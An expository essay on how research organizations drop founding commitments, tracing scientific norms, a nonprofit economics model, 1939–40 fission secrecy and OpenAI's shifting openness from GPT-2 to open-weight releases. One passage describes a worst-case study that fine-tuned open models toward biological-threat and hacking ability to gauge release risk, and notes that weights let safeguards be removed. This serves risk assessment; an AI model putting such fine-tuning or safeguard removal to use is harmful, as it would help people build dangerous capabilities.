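# How Research Organizations Abandon Founding Commitments and Justify It

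## What a founding commitment is and who can change it

A founding commitment is a rule that an organization adopts at or near its start and uses to win trust, money or staff. Scientific and technology organizations often make such commitments. For example, a laboratory may promise to publish whatever it finds, a research company may incorporate as a nonprofit, or an institute may declare that it will not work for any army. Some organizations later reverse a commitment by permitting what it ruled out. They may announce the reversal publicly or quietly change their practice, which outsiders notice months later. Physicists argued over a reversal in the late 1930s, when a few of them proposed to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and companies that build artificial intelligence argue over several today.

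Most of these promises concern openness, nonprofit status or neutrality. Openness means publishing results, methods, data, computer code or the trained parameters ("weights") of an AI model so that others can use them. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, incorporated as a nonprofit. Neutrality means refusing to serve one side in a war, a political contest or a dispute between states. The Red Cross, for example, treats the wounded of every army.

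Each of these can exist without the others. For example, a nonprofit laboratory can do secret work for an air force, and a company with shareholders can publish all its code. An organization that has dropped openness may therefore still correctly describe itself as a nonprofit.

### Merton's norms and Mitroff's counter-norms

Scientists expected openness of one another long before companies advertised it. *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), gives the standard description of what scientists expected, in the form of four norms. Universalism requires them to judge claims by impersonal tests, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making the claim. Communism, which later writers usually call communalism, makes findings the common property of the scientific community and leaves the discoverer little claim beyond recognition. Merton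 attributes disinterestedness more to institutions than to character, because other experts can check results, which gives scientists a reason to behave honestly whatever their private motives. Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in, even about beliefs that clergy or officials hold sacred.

Merton called the norm behind openness "communism" and secrecy its "antithesis." He used Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished, as the test case. Colleagues admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his silence, although he had nothing to gain by it. Merton also saw that the norm conflicted with property law. An American court had ruled in 1897 that an inventor may withhold knowledge from the public, and some scientists, including Einstein, had taken out patents. Merton thought some of this patenting was defensive, meant to keep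 the work available to everyone.

The record was worse on universalism, the norm that bears on neutrality. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto for their country's cause. French and British colleagues replied in kind, and each side accused the other of nationalist bias and incompetence. Merton concluded that the scientists reaffirmed the norm by condemning each other for breaking it, because an accusation of bias has force only where people accept that science should be impartial. Similarly, an organization that takes back a promise and explains itself at length reaffirms the rule it is breaking, because nobody explains an exception to a rule that has no standing.

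Ian Mitroff tested this picture on working scientists. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he followed forty-two of the most prestigious lunar rock researchers for three and a half years. When asked which colleagues would cling to a pet theory of the moon regardless of what the rocks showed, they kept naming the same few people. Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that virtually all of them laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer, and many thought scientists ought to have strong prior commitments. "Bias has a role to play in science and it serves it well," one said, reasoning that somebody must argue each side of the evidence.

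Mitroff concluded that each norm has a counter-norm that scientists also honour. The course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) list them. Under particularism, the counter-norm to universalism, a person's standing affects how their claims are received. The counter-norm to disinterestedness is a duty to serve one's own circle of colleagues, and the counter-norm to skepticism is a duty to believe one's own findings while doubting everyone else's. Under solitariness, the counter-norm to communism, discoverers may control what happens to their discoveries, and secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act".

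Mitroff granted that many of the scientists' reasons might be rationalizations, but thought them worth recording as the rules by which people actually worked. His sample was small and eminent, and it came from a field that one interviewee described as short of experiments and full of theorists, so the study cannot show how common the counter-norms are. It does show that partiality and secrecy have respectable defenders inside science, so a laboratory that stops publishing can justify itself by norms that already exist. Support for Merton's norms is also weaker than his readers might suppose. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* reports a survey in which only a small majority of researchers were committed to communalism, universalism and skepticism. The answers on disinterestedness were even less clear, and a small majority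 thought that researchers should change their interests to get funding.

### Where a commitment stands

Merton noted that nobody had codified the ethos of science, so one has to infer it from habit, writings on the scientific spirit, and people's indignation when someone violates it. An organization that wants a firmer promise writes it down, and the type of document determines who can undo it.

| Where the commitment stands | Who can change it | Who can object |
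|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (the document that creates a corporation in law) | The directors, together with members or shareholders where these have a vote, by filing an amendment with the state | The state's attorney general, where charitable assets are at stake; members or shareholders; donors only in limited cases |
| Treaty | The member states, by the amendment procedure in the treaty, which may require every member's consent | Any member state, by refusing consent or by leaving |
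| Funder's contract | The funder and the recipient together | Either party, in court or by ending the relationship; outsiders seldom have standing to sue |
| Charter, in the sense of a published statement of principles | The board or executives who issued it | Staff, partners and the public, by protest or resignation; courts rarely, unless a binding document refers to the charter |
| Policy page on a website | Executives, by editing the page | Staff, customers and journalists who compare versions; a consumer protection agency, if the old text misled buyers |
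| Custom | No one by decision; it lapses when enough people stop following it | Colleagues, by criticism or by refusing to cooperate |

The ways of objecting in the right-hand column vary widely. A member state of CERN can block a change to the convention, and an attorney general can take a nonprofit to court. Readers of the AI principles that Google published on a web page could complain. The people who relied on a promise (donors, early employees, users) appear mostly in the right-hand column and hardly ever in the middle one.

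The document matters less if the organization can get around it. Directors can keep the wording but interpret it differently, which is easy where the text refers to benefiting humanity and hard where it forbids a named activity. They can also move the work to a subsidiary or partner that the document does not cover. The promise that the public remembers may not be in the legally binding text. For example, a founder may talk in interviews about publishing everything while the certificate of incorporation mentions only research in the public interest. Anyone who wants to know whether a reversal broke a rule must first find out which text, if any, contained the rule.

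### Why an organization binds itself

Founders give up a good deal by making such promises, and economists have most fully explained why a founder would give up the right to profit. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's theory of contract failure the leading economic theory of nonprofits. Some goods are hard for the buyer to check. Parents cannot watch a nursery all day, and a donor who pays for famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive. An owner who keeps the profit has a strong incentive to skimp on such goods. The nondistribution constraint removes much of that incentive, so buyers and donors have grounds to trust a nonprofit where they would not trust a firm.

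Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a small model in which the founder can be entirely selfish. The founder chooses a legal form, sells one unit of a good and collects the price, and then decides on its quality, q. No court can verify quality, so buyers have no remedy and pay according to the quality they expect. They pay z if they expect the ideal quality, q*, and m less for each unit by which they expect quality to fall short of it.

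Producing quality q costs c(q), which rises faster as q grows. The founder is worse off by b for each unit of quality withheld, because of a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. In a for-profit firm, the founder keeps whatever is left of the price after production costs. In a nonprofit, the founder can take that surplus only as perks, such as better offices or shorter days, and values each dollar of it at d, which is less than 1.

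The founder chooses quality, q, after being paid. A for-profit founder raises quality until the cost of the next unit equals the founder's discomfort at withholding it, so c′(q) = b. For a nonprofit founder, a dollar saved on quality is worth only d, but the discomfort is the same, so the condition becomes d · c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Because d is below 1, the nonprofit delivers higher quality.

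To illustrate the trade with convenient numbers, suppose c(q) = q²/2, so that c′(q) = q, and let b = 1, d = 0.5 and the ideal quality be 3. Buyers would pay 15 for the ideal good and 5 less for each unit of expected shortfall.

| | Quality delivered | Price | Production cost | Surplus | Worth of surplus to founder | Cost to founder of quality withheld | Founder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
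| For-profit | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Nonprofit | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nonprofit that converts once the money is in | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |

The founder does better with the nonprofit (3 against 2.5) because the higher price more than makes up for the inconvenience of taking the surplus as perks. After payment, a founder who can turn the nonprofit into a for-profit firm faces the firm's incentives, drops quality to 1, and ends with 7.5. The founder therefore gains by making the promise and later by breaking it, without any change in character.

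Most of the founder's gain from converting comes from receiving cash instead of perquisites. If the founder converted and still delivered quality 2, the total would be 7, so the switch to cash accounts for 4 of the 4.5 gained. Cutting quality adds only the remaining 0.5, but it causes the buyers' entire loss, since they paid 10 for something worth 5 to them. A founder could therefore convert for the cash alone, sincerely intending to maintain quality, and then let it slip because each saving is now worth twice as much.

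Buyers who expected the conversion would pay 5 at the outset, leaving the founder with 2.5 again. The promise has value only if breaking it is expensive, and in this example conversion must cost the founder more than 4.5. Glaeser and Shleifer say that nonprofit status works as a commitment only if the founder cannot convert later and keep the profits. In 2001 they judged that American law made it "a pretty credible commitment" because a converted hospital, for example, was not free to use the money as it chose, though they acknowledged some abuses.

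The model also shows why success makes the promise harder to keep. Suppose the price of the ideal version rises from 15 to 17. A for-profit founder would then earn 4.5 and a nonprofit founder 4, so someone starting today would choose the for-profit form. The two would earn the same at a price of 16. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable organization is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because people want only a limited amount of perks such as nice offices. A founder who chose the nonprofit form when the field was poor may find, once it is lucrative, that every newcomer has chosen the for-profit form.

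Research organizations usually start with donors, whom the paper treats separately. A general gift to a firm goes to the owner and doesn't change the quality the firm chooses. In a nonprofit, the same gift raises quality, because the founder already has plenty of perquisites and is less tempted by more. Donors therefore have reason to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction, and so do volunteers, who by Glaeser and Shleifer's account supply nearly 40 percent of the labor in American nonprofits. Gifts fall as the organization finds other income, one for one in the model. Once an organization has large revenues, its budget depends much less on the people whom the promise first reassured.

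*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann in the *Michigan Law Review*, disputes part of this theory. It accepts a refined version of contract failure for nonprofits funded by donors but rejects it for those funded by customers, which it argues solve a different problem. The objection matters little for a laboratory funded by gifts, but it becomes important once the laboratory starts selling things, because the original reason for the nonprofit form then applies to a shrinking part of its work.

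*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) is a more thorough attack. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what a nonprofit manager and a firm's manager would each gain by cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer's result depends on that comparison, b against b/d. The evidence on quality is inconclusive. Glaeser and Shleifer cite for-profit nursing homes that used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, but concede that some hospital studies had trouble finding any difference. They suggest that quality a court cannot verify may also be hard for an economist to measure. If the critics are right, the nonprofit form protects less than donors believe, though founders would still have raised money because of that belief.

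### The pressures on a commitment

*The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992), by the organization theorist Christine Oliver, examines the erosion or discontinuity of practices that an organization once took for granted. Oliver argued that institutions are highly vulnerable under a variety of conditions, whereas colleagues had stressed how well they last. Oliver grouped the pressures on them into political, functional and social. Political pressure comes from shifts in interests and power, inside the organization or among those on whom it depends. Functional pressure arises when the practice looks useless or too expensive. Social pressure grows when the agreement behind the practice breaks up.

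The usual threats to a founding commitment fit this scheme fairly well. The cost of research is a functional pressure, and it becomes a political one as soon as a new funder pays for it. Financial pressure can come from lost revenue as well as from new money. Glaeser and Shleifer report that a significant number of American nonprofit hospitals converted to for-profit status when managed-care insurers reduced their revenue. In their view, the nonprofit form had assured doctors that any surplus would go to pay, perks and research, and this assurance lost its value as the surplus shrank.

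Competitors that never made the promise also make it harder to keep, because they can raise money from investors and read whatever an open laboratory publishes without giving anything back. Merton's norm of common ownership works as long as nearly everyone contributes, and those who still contribute lose more as others stop.

The state can fund, regulate or classify research, and it can conscript researchers. Merton observed that in wartime a man of science may become "a man of war", and the signatories of 1914 did so without being ordered to.

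New leaders bring social pressure because they inherit a promise that somebody else made. In the model, a successor can lower the quality of the same nonprofit without amending its certificate. Suppose withholding quality bothers the successor half as much as it bothered the founder, so that b is 0.5. The successor would then choose quality 1, the same as the for-profit firm, where the founder chose 2.

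Aksom (2021) argues in *Deinstitutionalization revisited* that Oliver's theory covers fewer cases than it seems to. People who truly take a practice for granted see it as a fact about the world, and they cannot weigh its drawbacks because no alternative occurs to them. On this view, practices that organizations evaluate and drop were merely popular. The argument risks being true by definition, since it implies that any abandoned practice was never an institution. It is still useful for understanding founding commitments. Founders announce a promise because they can imagine the opposite, and they advertise it to people who fear the opposite. Such a promise is open to reconsideration from the first day, and Oliver's pressures apply to it in full.

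### Legitimacy

An organization that reverses a founding commitment risks losing legitimacy as well as money. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) starts from Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. Suchman, a co-author of the chapter, has since recommended dropping "desirable" to keep legitimacy distinct from status and reputation. The reference to a social system matters when an organization has made promises to several audiences, because investors may find the end of a nonprofit proper while its donors find it outrageous.

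The word "assumption" matters as well, because much legitimacy consists in people not questioning the organization. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four states. An organization is accepted when people take it for granted, proper when someone has examined and approved it, debated when people actively disagree about it, and illegitimate when they judge against it. Deephouse and colleagues consider an accepted organization more secure than a proper one, even though only the proper one has passed an examination. Their example is an old food company that shoppers never think about and inspectors visit regularly. Its legitimacy is less secure with the inspectors than with the shoppers.

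This gives leaders a motive to change commitments without announcing it. An announcement invites scrutiny and can quickly make people question an organization they had accepted, while an unannounced edit to a policy page may leave its standing unchanged. But someone may compare the versions, and then the concealment becomes a grievance of its own.

Criticism goes deeper when it attacks an organization's purpose rather than its performance. Deephouse and colleagues cite Hirsch and Andrews, who called these value challenges and performance challenges. Someone who complains that an open laboratory publishes too slowly still accepts its purpose. If the complaint is that the laboratory has given up its commitment to publishing, the critic is asking why it should keep receiving gifts, tax exemption or the work of people who took lower pay to be there. Changing a founding commitment is more likely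 to draw a value challenge than changing an ordinary policy, because the commitment was part of the reason people supported the organization.

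## Closing research on grounds of danger

A laboratory that stops publishing because its results are dangerous has a better answer to critics than one that stops to protect its income, because it can claim to act for the public. Outsiders find this claim hard to check, since the laboratory often withholds the evidence of danger along with the results. They can still ask whether what it withheld is what could do harm, and whether it resumed publishing once harm looked unlikely. OpenAI has given danger as a reason for publishing less since 2018, and a lawsuit has made public much of what its founders said to each other in private. Nuclear physicists argued over the same question eighty years earlier, and historians now know how dangerous their results were.

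### Fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, realized in the early 1930s that an atom which released two particles for every one it absorbed could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the leading British physicists received the proposal coolly. They thought secrecy had no place in science and that the chain reaction was unworkable, as it was by the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted money because he had taken out a patent, though he had done so to control how others used his work.

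Early in 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

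In February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He raised the idea of withholding results and said he would cable if anyone agreed on steps. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

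At the end of March Szilard and his friends sent a detailed plan to Paris. Laboratories would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them until they were sure publication would do no harm. Meanwhile manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results secret, but he went along. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

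Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, so far as they knew, by two refugees on the margins of Columbia physics, and if others published first, the French might have trouble raising money for nuclear power. They expected the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. They also mistakenly believed, from an American press report, that the Washington group had already announced the main discovery. The Washington physicists had seen only delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. In early April Joliot cabled, "My opinion is to publish now."

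The next French paper, of 22 April, estimated three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led a British physicist to warn his government and several German physicists to write to theirs. According to Weart, it prompted official research programs in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

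Secrecy came a year later, in smaller steps. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on reactor design. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used to slow neutrons down in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Louis Turner of Princeton also withheld a paper that, without his realizing it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

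That June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step on Turner's route but had not seen its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a system for reviewing papers before publication. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission. The members cleared the papers they considered harmless and restricted the others to a small circle. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, which addressed the French worry about losing priority. Szilard had also asked for a fund to compensate young physicists, for whom not publishing was a real sacrifice. The government took no part. When Szilard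 approached its uranium committee in April, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

The physicists' secrecy closely matched the danger. They withheld the measurement of carbon's low neutron absorption and Turner's prediction, both steps toward a weapon, but let harmless papers be published. Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

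The reopening went less according to plan. Turner's paper did appear in the *Physical Review* after the war, but by then the American government controlled the field, and the physicists who had voluntarily closed it could no longer reopen it on their own. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they learned, but the War Department opposed them (Physics Today, 2012). Former Manhattan Project scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept" (Physics Today, 2012).

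### What OpenAI promised in 2015

OpenAI's founders made their promise while they were trying to hire. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced a nonprofit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and which would share any patents with the world. The encouragement to publish was not binding. One sentence of the announcement exists in two versions. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the founders as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely," but the version on OpenAI's website does not include "safely." That word would have helped OpenAI later, since it made distribution conditional on safety from the first day.

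The founders had already privately discussed conditions on releasing their work. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of their correspondence, includes a June 2015 message in which Sam Altman, later the chief executive, expected an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what to withhold. In November Altman told his co-founder Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The plan resembled Breit's committee, except that the reviewers would have sat on the board of the organization they were reviewing. The public announcement did not mention the plan. Musk wrote of the announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

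On 2 January 2016 a correspondent wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and cited an essay arguing this. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to the founders within the hour. The essay concerned a "hard takeoff," a very sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would let someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build unsafe AI first. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone would benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

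So within a month of announcing openness, the founders were privately treating it as temporary and valuing it for the staff it attracted. They resemble the founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, who gains first from the promise and later from dropping it. They were prepared to disclose part of the plan, though. That March Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI gave away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example with a dangerous technology. The draft does not mention recruitment. Eight years later, after Musk had sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in its defense and ended the quotation with an ellipsis where the words about recruitment begin.

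OpenAI made the forecast official in its 2018 Charter. It still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future," and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The clause sets no threshold for withholding research and does not specify who would apply one, whereas Altman's 2015 plan had at least named the board. Because the clause was a prediction rather than a promise, OpenAI could present each later closure as something it had told everyone to expect.

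### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first invoked the clause on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which described GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. The company released a small version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

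It then released larger versions one at a time. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them to the figures below.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse; no evidence yet either way |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
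| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its text almost as credible as *New York Times* articles (72% against 83%) |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; readers rated the text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the previous size |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report what OpenAI learned in the nine months. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and no sharing of clearly malicious code. They showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2, so OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of some of the people it warned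 about. They conceded that this kind of monitoring would miss states and skilled criminals.

Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions under a legal agreement. One of them, a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In its account of the final release, OpenAI reported that its own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which it considered too low to rely on. A few months earlier, it had estimated that a working detector would need 99.9% or more. Despite these findings, OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported that day, because actual misuse was rare, the last increase in size added little, and withholding the model no longer stopped anyone capable of building one.

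OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2 corresponded only loosely to the danger. Because OpenAI had published the method, withholding the weights kept the model only from people who could not train one themselves, and those people turned out to have few plans to use it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned in MIT Technology Review "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to create some. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* similarly defended the decision as the start of a habit of weighing misuse before release.

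The reopening is the best part of OpenAI's record. In February it promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did so, then published what it had learned along with the last model. However, it remained the sole judge of its release decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering results without fear of losing access.

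Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry over releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced," but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment," releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt to each. "Misplaced" is a fair description of the forecast about GPT-2, but less so of the decision to withhold the weights, which OpenAI described at the time as a precaution under uncertainty and which delayed their release by nine months.

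### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, went further in 2018, announcing that most of its new research would stay private unless someone made a case for publishing it. Its leaders feared that insights into how to make AI safe might also help others build it faster. They also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to judge whether each idea was safe to share.

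MIRI's secrecy is hard to explain by financial gain, because it had no product to protect and relied on donors, who had less to judge it by when its research was private. About two years later, its leaders wrote that the main research effort had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to keep it at the center of their work. They were judging the research, not the secrecy, but the secrecy kept outsiders from learning from the failure or telling whether the ideas had been dangerous. If the ideas did not work, there was much less reason to keep them private, but a failed approach to safety might still contain something useful for building AI, and that possibility can justify secrecy indefinitely.

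### GPT-4 and the argument from competition

By March 2023 OpenAI had a for-profit arm, billions of dollars from Microsoft and paying customers. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the new model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omission to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." It said it planned to give technical details to third parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but did not say in that passage who they would be or when they would get them.

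Sutskever, by then chief scientist, ranked the two reasons in an interview for Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published the day after GPT-4 came out. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" but expected that to change. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful.

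He repeated the ranking a month later at Stanford. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said the best reason for open source was to prevent a few companies from concentrating power. But he asked the audience to imagine a system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, handling the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. Somewhere below that level of ability, he said, open release would become "obviously irresponsible." He said present models had not reached that point and the field was in "the competitive phase."

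His admission of error fits poorly with his 2016 email, in which he treated openness as right for the time being because it helped recruitment, and expected to abandon it. Either he had believed in openness more than the email suggests, or the error he admitted in 2023 was the public promise, which most people had taken to be permanent. His ranking of the reasons is easier to believe, because the company would have looked better if he had put safety first.

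The details that OpenAI withheld fit his ranking. Someone who wanted to write spam or propaganda with GPT-4 needed access to the model, which OpenAI was selling, and would have gained little from knowing how many parameters it had. A rival company or a government could use that information. The safety argument therefore applies to the danger of well-funded groups building such systems sooner and with less care, and hardly applies to misuse by ordinary customers.

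Critics thought the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people needed to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it would fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never been driven in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that a company had the right to keep such details secret, but asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Others suspected that OpenAI feared copyright claims over its training data. Sutskever answered that training data was technology and that the company withheld it for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

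He conceded some merit to the argument that wider study of models helps with safeguards, and pointed to the research institutions to which OpenAI had given access. OpenAI had already made a general defense of controlled access in a post on language model safety and misuse, arguing that its approach had let it measure and reduce harms better than a hands-off one would have. It admitted that it had been slow to respond to some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the power controlled access gave a few companies, and wanted independent third parties to have a larger part in such decisions.

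### The return to open weights

Altman made his own admission of error on 31 January 2025, but in favor of more openness. A Reddit user had asked him about releasing model weights. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), an agency report in Fortune, quotes him as replying that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy," that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with R1, a cheap and capable model that it presented as open source, and Altman admitted that OpenAI's lead would shrink. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had further reasons to change, because business customers wanted the flexibility of open models and a smaller lead made a fully closed approach harder to justify.

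OpenAI's chief scientist called openness a mistake in 2023, when the company was protecting its lead. Its chief executive called being closed a mistake in 2025, when the company was losing customers' goodwill to open competitors. Both statements suited the company's business interests at the time, and neither man said that the danger had changed.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive license. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, five years and nine months earlier, though it had opened other kinds of model in between, such as the speech recognizer Whisper. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the models' parameter counts and network architecture, the kind of detail the company had withheld for GPT-4.

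This time OpenAI measured the danger before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which a program must break into a system to find a hidden token. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company classes as "High" risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another company's open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

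Joliot reasoned the same way in 1939, when he thought the main result was already out. He was relying on a garbled press report, whereas OpenAI tested the other models itself. The argument's weakness is that each laboratory can point to the previous one's release, so released models become more capable without anyone having decided that they should. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, and three outside expert groups reviewed the method. The company still made the decision alone, and nobody can recall the weights after release if someone finds a better attack.

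Outsiders saw the reopening as partial. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property "under wraps." OpenAI released models that performed close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and described the training data only in outline. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that these models were safe to release. That does not explain why it kept the rest closed, since it published no similar test of whether disclosing the contents of its training data, for example, would do harm.

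### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Other companies were becoming less open about their research as OpenAI became slightly more so. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI developers on what they disclose about training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score rose from 2023 to 2024 and fell in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, long one of the field's most prolific publishers, had tightened its internal review and was delaying papers on generative AI that it regarded as strategic. The company replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to outside research. A rule based on strategic value is about competition, so it can hold back a harmless paper that would help a rival and let through a risky one that would not. A delay of some months is also much better suited to protecting a commercial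 lead than to guarding against a lasting danger.

Meta's case is closer to OpenAI's. In early 2025 it was still, according to the agency report on Altman's remark, one of the companies that set themselves apart by letting developers see inside their models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in 2024 that releasing models openly made AI safer and was good for Meta. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He may have been right, but he did not name any capability that anyone had measured.

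OpenAI can now cite a specific danger as a reason to withhold a model's weights. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Withholding its weights is as well suited to the danger as withholding the carbon measurement was in 1940, because anyone who had the weights could remove the safeguards. Sutskever's prediction that safety would one day become the obvious reason for withholding research has come true for weights like these, but it does not explain OpenAI's secrecy in March 2023, which he himself attributed mainly to competition.

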